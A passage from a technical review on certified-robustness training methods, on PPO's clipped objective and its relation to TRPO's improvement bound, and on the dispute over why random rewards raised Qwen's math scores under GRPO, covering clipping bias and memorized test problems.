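With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in every row, which supports the explanation. The support is weaker at the larger radii, where unsmoothed IBP is still the best method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, smoothing made CROWN slightly worse, and the order changed only because IBP lost more. The smoothed runs also differed from the others in starting from adversarially trained networks, which may account for some of the change.

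A variant that needs less compute averages the gradients at two perturbed settings of the weights. On a larger network at 2/255, it let CROWN certify 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images, versus 56.4% for a leading IBP-based method on the same network. It still took too much compute for Balauca and colleagues to run on the much larger network used for the field's best results. They also say the paradox may have causes besides the ones they tested.

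### Training on a box that is too small

The methods that outperformed plain IBP kept its simple arithmetic but gave up the guarantee that the training loss bounds the worst-case loss. Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, first runs an attack to find a damaging input. It then places a small box around that input, inside the allowed region, and applies IBP only to that box. The intervals start out narrower and accumulate much less error. But the worst input may lie outside the box, so the training loss can fall below the worst-case loss. Such a loss is called *unsound*, because a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust.

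This doesn't invalidate the certificates, because a separate, sound verifier produces them by checking the whole region after training. The verifier uses tighter relaxations and splits difficult cases in two, which would be too slow at every training step. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR raised ordinary accuracy from 66.8% to 79.2% and certified accuracy from 52.9% to 62.8%.

How much a smaller training box helps depends on the verifier. Müller and colleagues varied the size of the box and certified each network with three verifiers. When training used the full region, all three certified about the same share of images. As the box shrank, the share that interval arithmetic could certify fell quickly, while the share that the most precise verifier could certify rose before eventually falling. With a smaller box, training only had to make the network simple enough for the stronger verifier, not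 for interval arithmetic.

SABR's training gradient was closer in direction than IBP's to the gradients of the loss on both adversarial examples and unaltered images, which is evidence of the reduced pressure. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for SABR and 0.80 for IBP on adversarial examples, and 0.81 and 0.56 on unaltered images. In a separate comparison by Mao, Müller and colleagues, SABR certified more images than IBP even though its tightness at 2/255 was only 0.18, so provable robustness does not require near-exact intervals.

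Another method, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. One lies below the worst-case loss and the other above it, so their errors partly cancel. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the adversarial part with a term that trains the network to match the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher. Their method, AD-CERT, has the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks in their comparison. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy:

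| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

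Ordinary training of the same seven-layer ReLU architecture reaches 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes. SortNet's architecture limits how much its output can change when the input changes, which works especially well at 8/255.

Loose intervals are still standard for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to their favorable optimization properties and notes that verifiers use tighter methods. The unsound losses have improved certified accuracy over plain IBP by 8 or 9 points at small radii, but by about half a point at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

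Kaulen and colleagues tuned four IBP-based methods across the full trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP performed best at small radii, but at 8/255 plain IBP was still among the best choices for high ordinary accuracy. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. Tuning on separate validation data gave worse results in every case, so the published accuracies are probably too high. The certificates for individual test images are still valid, but a verifier could probably certify a smaller share of new images.

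## From trust-region bounds to PPO's clipped objective

SABR and similar methods could train on a loss that was no longer a bound because a verifier checked the finished network. Reinforcement learning also dropped the guarantee from its training objective, but it has no such verifier, so designers have to run the new policy and measure its reward to find out whether an update helped. The training objective began as a lower bound on expected reward, and two rounds of simplification turned it into the clipped objective of *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), now one of the most widely used algorithms in the field.

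### Judging a new policy by old data

An agent such as a simulated walking robot takes many actions in a row, and each action affects the *state* it faces next. The target is the expected *return* $J(\pi)$, where the return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, often 0.99. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is how much the expected return changes if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, instead of following $\pi$ from $s$ onward.

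Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted number of visits the new policy is expected to make to state $s$. The proof adds up the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path. Each advantage is, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. The values cancel between neighbouring steps, which leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's.

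This formula is hard to optimize because the visits depend on the new policy, while the data come from the old one. The usual surrogate replaces $\rho_{\pi'}$ with $\rho_\pi$:

$$S_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a).$$

At $\pi' = \pi$, the surrogate has the same value and slope as the return, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. Over longer steps, the surrogate can badly overestimate or underestimate the return.

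Suppose an agent can either enter a room or stop and earn nothing. Inside the room, a good action earns 1 and a bad one loses 1. The old policy enters with probability 0.1 and then acts well with probability 0.6, so its expected return is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A new policy always enters but acts well only with probability 0.4, so its expected return is −0.20. The surrogate estimate for the new policy is 0.16. This is too high because it values each extra entry at 0.2, the old policy's average return inside the room. It also gives the new policy's additional mistakes a tenth of their proper weight, because the old policy entered the room only a tenth as often.

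### A bound that guarantees improvement

Kakade and Langford avoided this by changing the policy only slightly. In their *conservative policy iteration*, the agent at each step follows a seemingly better policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. The agent is still following the old policy after $t$ steps with probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, and until it departs, it visits states as often as before. The surrogate's error therefore comes only from what happens after a departure. This error is of order $\alpha^2$, while the gain is of order $\alpha$, so a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees improvement.

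The guaranteed steps are tiny. If $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards and rescaled returns both lie between 0 and 1, and the better-looking policy has an average advantage of 0.1, the recommended $\alpha$ is 0.00025, or one action in 4,000. The guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any two policies. They proved that

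$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; S_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4 e \gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $e$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. At $\pi' = \pi$ the KL divergence is zero, so the bound equals the return. Maximizing the bound therefore can't lower the return, for the same reason that a round of EM can't lower the likelihood. Schulman and colleagues point out that both methods belong to the same family. Repeating the procedure gives a sequence of policies whose returns never fall, provided that the advantages are exact.

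At $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $C$ is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 times $e$, or 39,600$e$. Let $d$ be the largest amount of probability that an update moves between actions in any one state. The surrogate can gain at most $2de$ per visit, and the discounted visits add up to 100, so the total gain is at most $200de$. The KL divergence is at least $d^2$ in the state where the policy changes most, so the penalty is at least $39{,}600\,e\,d^2$. The bound can therefore rise only if $d$ is below 200/39,600, or about half a percentage point, however large the advantages are.

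### TRPO's constraint

*Trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), the practical algorithm in the same paper, replaces the penalty with a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence from the old policy. It maximizes the surrogate over the policies within this limit, which form the *trust region*. Enforcing the limit in every state is impractical, so TRPO limits the average divergence over the states that the old policy visited. It also estimates the advantages from samples.

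These changes make the steps much larger but remove the guarantee. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tuned $\delta$ on three simulated robots and settled on values from 0.04 to 0.13. At a divergence of 0.07 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty in the original bound would be at least 2,772$e$. By the exact formula, no update can change the return by more than 100$e$, so the bound rules out no outcome at this distance. Schulman and colleagues nevertheless report that TRPO tends to improve steadily in practice.

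### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO needs second-order information about the KL divergence, which is costly for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted a method that used only ordinary gradients and could take many steps on the same batch of data. For each sampled action, let $r$ be the probability ratio, $A$ the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ the clip range, typically 0.2. PPO maximizes the average of

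$$\min\big(rA,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With a clip range of 0.2, four cases show how this works:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the ratio |
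| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the ratio |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first and last rows, the update has already moved the probability far enough in the rewarded direction, so moving it further does not increase the objective. In the middle rows, the probability has moved the wrong way, and the gradient remains so that training can correct it. Taking the minimum preserves this gradient. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum and kept only the clipped term, and training failed on every task they tried.

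Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. Using neither scored −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

### What the clipped objective bounds

The clipped objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. It is not a lower bound on the return, because the surrogate can exceed the return. The PPO paper correctly describes it as a lower bound on the unclipped objective in the derivation, but calls it a lower bound on "the performance of the policy" in the introduction.

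The agent choosing whether to enter a room shows the difference. The table adds the old return to both objectives, so that all three columns are on the same scale:

| Policy | Surrogate | Clipped objective | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: enters 10% of the time, acts well 60% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Enters always, acts well 40% | 0.160 | −0.013 | −0.200 |
| Enters 12% of the time, acts well 58.1% | 0.0202 | 0.0202 | 0.0194 |

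Clipping helps with the large update. The return falls below that of the old policy, but the surrogate rises. The clipped objective falls, though it is still higher than the return. In the last row, every ratio is within the clip range, so clipping changes nothing. Both objectives rise slightly while the return falls, which could not happen if either were a lower bound that equals the return at the old policy.

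*PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) states that the clipped surrogate is not a lower bound on the improvement in return, so it does not generally guarantee that the return will improve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still wrongly describes the result of clipping as "monotonic improvement within a trust region".

The distinction disappears when the agent acts only once. If a language model's whole response counts as one action, the state is the prompt, and the policy does not affect which prompts arrive. The surrogate then equals the return, so the clipped objective is a lower bound on the return when the advantages are exact and the objective is averaged over all possible samples. Treating each token as a separate action brings the mismatch back, because earlier tokens determine the state in which the model chooses later ones. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control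 via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an improvement guarantee in another special setting, a control method that samples from Gaussian distributions. The method's objective improves whenever the clipped surrogate does not decrease.

### A flat objective does not hold the policy in place

PPO's objective isn't a bound on the return, and it doesn't reliably keep the policy close to the old one, which could have made it safe without a bound. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), clipping limits the surrogate's incentive but doesn't limit the ratio or the KL divergence itself.

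At the start of each round of updates, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the first step is therefore identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate, and a large first step can move the ratios far outside the clipping range. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the optimizer.

Once a ratio is outside the range in the rewarded direction, its own gradient is zero and can't pull it back. Gradients from other samples still move it, because all actions share the same network parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that a small step pushes such a ratio further out whenever the overall gradient points in a direction that moves it outward. In about a million samples from their benchmark tasks, this condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, can also push the ratio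 further out.

They also prove that the KL divergence can be infinite even when the sampled action's ratio stays within the range. Suppose there are three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the agent samples the first. An update could leave its probability at 0.4, raise the second to nearly 0.6 and reduce the third to nearly zero. The sampled action's ratio is 1, but the KL divergence grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same concern about actions that the agent did not sample.

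The ratio is also a poor measure of how much probability has moved. If a token's probability triples from 0.0001 to 0.0003, its ratio is far outside the range, but the change is negligible. A drop from 0.90 to 0.75 gives a ratio of 0.83, which is within the range, even though 0.15 of the total probability has moved to other tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that clipping therefore slows learning on rare tokens and can allow destabilizing changes to common ones.

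### Measuring the trust region

Wang and colleagues recorded the ratios at the end of each round of updates on simulated robotics tasks. A clip range of 0.2 set the upper limit at 1.2, but the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the clipping limits. Clipping still restrained the policy, since ratios and KL divergences were much larger with a clip range of 0.6 or no clipping, and both variants failed on all the tasks.

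Their first remedy, *rollback*, reverses the slope of the objective outside the range, so the gradient pulls the ratio back. Their final method, Truly PPO, penalizes the KL divergence when it exceeds a threshold and the sampled action's term has improved. Late in training, Truly PPO's average reward was 4,085 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, compared with 3,276 for PPO. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 3,264, compared with 2,849 for PPO. Truly PPO did slightly worse than PPO on a swimming task.

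Wang and colleagues also prove that Truly PPO guarantees improvement if the penalty's weight is the constant $C$ from the TRPO bound and the divergence is the maximum over all states. Their experiments used a weight of 5 and the divergence in each sampled state, so the proof does not cover the algorithm they tested. The better results are evidence that keeping the new policy close to the old one helps, but they are not evidence for the bound.

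On a simulated humanoid, Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded PPO's limit, but the average KL divergence stayed within the limit they had chosen for TRPO. PPO was therefore maintaining an average-KL trust region on this task, even though its objective clips only ratios.

They suspected that details of the implementation were responsible for much of PPO's behaviour. The standard code includes nine additions that the core algorithm does not require, such as rescaling rewards, normalizing observations and reducing the learning rate over time. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and task:

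| Algorithm | Limit on the update | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | Clipping | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | None | Yes, tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL constraint | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | KL constraint | Yes, tuned | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The additions mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. They also changed how far the policy moved. With PPO-M, the average KL divergence tended to rise throughout training, while with full PPO it peaked halfway and then fell.

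PPO without clipping did worse than standard PPO on Walker2d but about as well on the other two tasks. This seems to contradict the failures that Wang and colleagues saw when they removed clipping, and the −0.39 in the original PPO paper. Tuning probably explains much of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for the unclipped version, and the learning rates they found were at most a fifth of PPO's on all three tasks. Smaller steps, like clipping, keep the policy near the old one. Clipping may therefore matter more for making larger learning rates safe than for the best achievable result.

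### When the surrogate rises and the reward falls

None of these measurements directly shows whether training exploited the gap between surrogate and return. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested this by moving a policy's parameters in the direction of its next update. At each point, they computed the surrogate and estimated the true reward from a million state-action pairs.

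Early in training on the humanoid task, the surrogate and the true reward rose together. Later, the direction that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward, which is a simple form of exploitation.

Part of the mismatch came from small samples. Standard implementations compute each update from about 2,000 state-action pairs, and gradients from so few samples had weak, and sometimes zero or negative, correlations with an estimate from ten million pairs. When Ilyas and colleagues used several orders of magnitude more samples per TRPO update, the surrogate matched the true reward much more closely. PPO's update directions still lowered the reward, so noise alone does not explain its failure.

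The remaining causes are that the new policy visits different states and that the advantages are estimates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The estimates depend on a *value network*, also called a critic, which predicts the return from each state. On Walker2d its predictions were off by about 50%. The 2015 bound assumes exact advantages, so even a faithful implementation would lose its guarantee here.

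The agents in these plots still improved over training as a whole. A bad update does limited damage if the next round starts with fresh data from the new policy, because the ratios return to 1 and the surrogate again matches the return in value and slope, apart from estimation errors. Many implementations also stop reusing a batch if the KL divergence grows too large.

### Convergence without a bound

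The main argument for PPO is that it works across many tasks. In the original experiments, it beat earlier policy-gradient methods on almost all the continuous control tasks. It also had the highest average reward over all of training on 30 of 49 Atari games, though ACER, a more complicated method, came first on more games than PPO when only the last 100 episodes counted. PPO has since become widely used, including for training language models from human feedback, where its clipping raises further problems.

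Theorists have also proved that variants of PPO converge, without assuming that the objective is a bound on the return. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) gives the first proof that a variant of the clipped algorithm converges to the best policy. An earlier proof covered a version with a KL penalty instead of clipping.

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, set aside the connection to TRPO and treat PPO as policy-gradient ascent that reuses its data. The first step on each batch follows the true policy gradient, and later steps follow an increasingly biased version. They prove that the bias is at most proportional to the distance from the parameters that produced the batch. With exact gradients, $N$ batches, $K$ steps per batch and a sufficiently small learning rate $\eta$, the smallest squared gradient of the return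 seen during training is at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{\eta N K} + \frac{\eta^2}{6}(K-1)(2K-1)B^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the initial return falls short of the best possible, and $B$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Reusing each batch more often shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. With $K=1$ there is no reuse, and the second term vanishes.

Döring and colleagues simplify the clipping by dropping the gradient whenever a ratio leaves the range, whatever the sign of the advantage. They call this change minor, but it gives the same gradient as PPO without the minimum, which failed on every task when Wang and colleagues tested it. A convergence guarantee for small enough steps is compatible with that failure and doesn't explain why standard PPO succeeds.

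In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) bound how close training comes to a point where the return's gradient is zero. Their analysis keeps PPO's actual clipping rule and a value network that learns alongside the policy. It assumes that every update stays within a fixed KL budget and that no relevant action's probability falls below some minimum, and they say it does not cover unrestricted PPO with neural networks. Clipping adds an error to the bound proportional to the KL budget times $(1 + 1/\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the clip range. The squared factor is 36 for a clip range of 0.2 and 121 for a range of 0.1, so a narrower range weakens the guarantee. The proof relies on the assumed KL budget to keep the new policy close to the old one, and clipping only adds bias.

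## Clipping in reinforcement learning for language models

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers. The program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The usual objective includes PPO's clipping. In 2025, some models improved even when their rewards were random, and researchers still disagree about whether clipping was the reason.

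### The GRPO objective

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) in 2024. It drops PPO's value network and judges each response against others to the same prompt. For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

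If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

Every token in a response shares the response's advantage, but each has its own probability ratio $r_{i,t}$. GRPO maximizes the average over prompts of

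$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The original version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. As in PPO, the clipped objective is a lower bound on the same objective without clipping, but not on the expected reward.

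### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba specialized for mathematics. They replaced the correct-answer reward with several less informative ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. After 300 steps, it had gained:

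| A response earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches that answer, using only problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards also worked when the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models.

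The gains from random rewards also failed to transfer to other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models usually stayed flat or got worse when trained on random rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models benefited more clearly from the other rewards than from random ones.

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that training could have strengthened. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Under random rewards, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%. Making the model begin with a statement that it would use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening reduced the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

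The switch to code probably explains only part of the 21.4-point gain. If every answer used code and those answers stayed 60.9% accurate, the model would gain 11.5 points. The starting score was also unusually easy to improve, since adding irrelevant Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised accuracy to 68.8% without training. The gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned any mathematics.

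### How clipping could favor likely outputs

With random rewards, the advantage does not depend on the response and averages zero. Without clipping, each token's gradient is its advantage times the gradient of its ratio, so the expected gradient is also zero. Clipping removes some of these gradients, and which ones it removes depends on the ratio:

| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect |
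|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1-\epsilon$ | Raises the ratio | No gradient | Raises the ratio |
| Within the range | Raises the ratio | Lowers the ratio | None |
| Above $1+\epsilon$ | No gradient | Lowers the ratio | Lowers the ratio |

Once a ratio has left the range, clipping pushes it back on average. This calculation fits Shao and colleagues' setup because they used each response for only one of the eight updates in a round, so a response's own random reward could not have affected its ratio before that update.

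The same result follows from the gap between the unclipped and clipped objectives. Under random rewards, the unclipped objective has an expected value of zero for every policy, so the expected clipped objective is minus the expected gap. Any systematic improvement in the clipped objective must come from shrinking that gap.

Clipping can push a very likely token's probability back up into the range but not back down, because a probability can't exceed 1. With a clip range of 0.2, a token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, but clipping pushes it up if it falls below 0.68. No token that starts above 0.83 can reach its upper limit. A token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping corrects any change of more than 0.004 in either direction.

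Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping gradually moves probability toward outputs that were already likely. For Qwen2.5-Math, those outputs include code, and its answers that contain code are more often correct. Most of the Llama and OLMo models they tested wrote no code. One fine-tuned OLMo model included code in 98% of its answers but was less accurate when it did. If they are right, the bias affects every model, but whether it raises accuracy depends on which outputs were already likely.

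### Runs without clipping

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the loss in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each set of responses was used for only one update, which kept every ratio at 1. With clipping, the average token probability and the share of answers with code both rose, and accuracy improved by about 21 points. There was no reliable gain on average without clipping.

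These comparisons are imperfect. The runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so they also had less opportunity to change. The runs without clipping made the usual number of updates, but their results varied widely, and some reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the June 2025 version of their paper, but they present clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

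Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems, learning rate, group size and clip range, and got a different result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping was also rare, affecting about 0.1% of tokens on average (roughly four in a response of 4,096) and never more than 0.2%.

They also derived a limit on how much the upper clip can change the objective. At their settings, the unclipped term is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

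This comparison is inconclusive because it uses average absolute sizes, which ignore direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped term is large but points in a random direction, so most of it cancels over time. The total of pushes in a constant direction grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total of random pushes grows only with its square root. A constant push one seventeenth as large would catch up after about $17^2 = 289$ steps. The theorem does not show how much of the clipping correction is constant. It also assumes a simplified update that adjusts each token's probability separately, whereas in a real network the tokens share parameters.

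### Reward errors and stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. They define the damage as the total advantage that correct responses would get from true rewards minus what they get from random ones, before dividing by the standard deviation. Its mean and variance are

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

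In a group of 16, the expected damage is 4 if 8 responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This fits their observation that accuracy fluctuated less in models that started near 70% than in those that started near 50%.

The formula for expected damage does not explain why accuracy should rise. The expected damage equals the entire advantage that true rewards would have given the correct responses, so the remaining signal averages zero at every level of skill. The formula also gives the same damage for a model with 2 correct responses as for one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models, more of the damage comes from failing to reward correct responses than from rewarding wrong ones, but this does not make the average signal positive.

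The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model improved when trained on random rewards, both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients exploded. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved less. On harder training problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed little meaningful improvement, while the distilled Llama and the stronger QwQ-32B improved.

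### Memorized test problems

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2.0% correctly.

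Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded as the problems became longer. They also found that the base model scores much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it, and that most of its apparent gain from training only recovers this loss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern about baselines by comparing the scores in several RLVR papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations.

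Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues themselves argue that clipping strengthens memorized answers because the model already assigns them high probability. They compare a token at probability 0.85 with one at 0.5. They expect the second token's probability to stay between its clipping limits of 0.4 and 0.6, where it receives no average push. But the token at 0.85 also receives no average push while its probability is between 0.68 and 1, so their argument establishes the direction of the bias but not that the bias is large enough to have this effect.

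Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. After training on incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math assigned higher probability to MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of the problems and answers. Llama's predictions got worse on both. Copying activations, especially those from the feed-forward layers, from the trained Qwen into the original model reproduced much of the accuracy gain. A similar transplant had little effect in Llama. This shows where in the network the change acts, but the evidence for memorization is partly circular, because they treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards.

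Memorization can't explain every gain from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers release versions from throughout its training. One came from the end of ordinary pretraining, and the other from shortly after the start of a later stage with more carefully selected data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses, and both then trained on each set with identical random rewards. There were 16 runs per combination:

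| Responses from | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the number of correct responses that happened to earn a reward can't fully explain the gain. In a separate test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random tokens can't teach arithmetic, so training must have made existing abilities easier to use.

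Judging random rewards by their best runs overstates how useful they are, because identifying those runs requires the correct answers. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of training, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

### What the dispute turns on

Studies disagree mainly about what happens without clipping. Shao and colleagues found no reliable average gain, while Chen and colleagues often saw gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in RLVR, considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Prompts alone could matter a great deal. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official prompt, which gives a low starting score, while Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of their training software.

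The two sides also rely on different kinds of evidence. A successful run without clipping shows that clipping isn't necessary for a gain, but not that clipping has no effect on average. A zero expected gradient also doesn't mean that average accuracy must stay the same. Random updates still move the parameters, and because accuracy is not a linear function of them, these movements can raise or lower it on average. To settle the question, researchers would need many runs with and without clipping, using the same prompts and number of updates, and would need to test the models on problems they have not seen.

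Whatever the mechanism, the practical lesson is the same: the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing RLVR methods on several model families and including random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the broader conclusion that RLVR tolerates noisy rewards. It reports that adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling did no better than standard GRPO on a truly noisy dataset.

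### Clipping and entropy

Clipping has a clearer effect on *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over its possible outputs. When entropy falls too far, the model gives nearly the same response every time and stops finding new solutions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the two clipping limits separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*.

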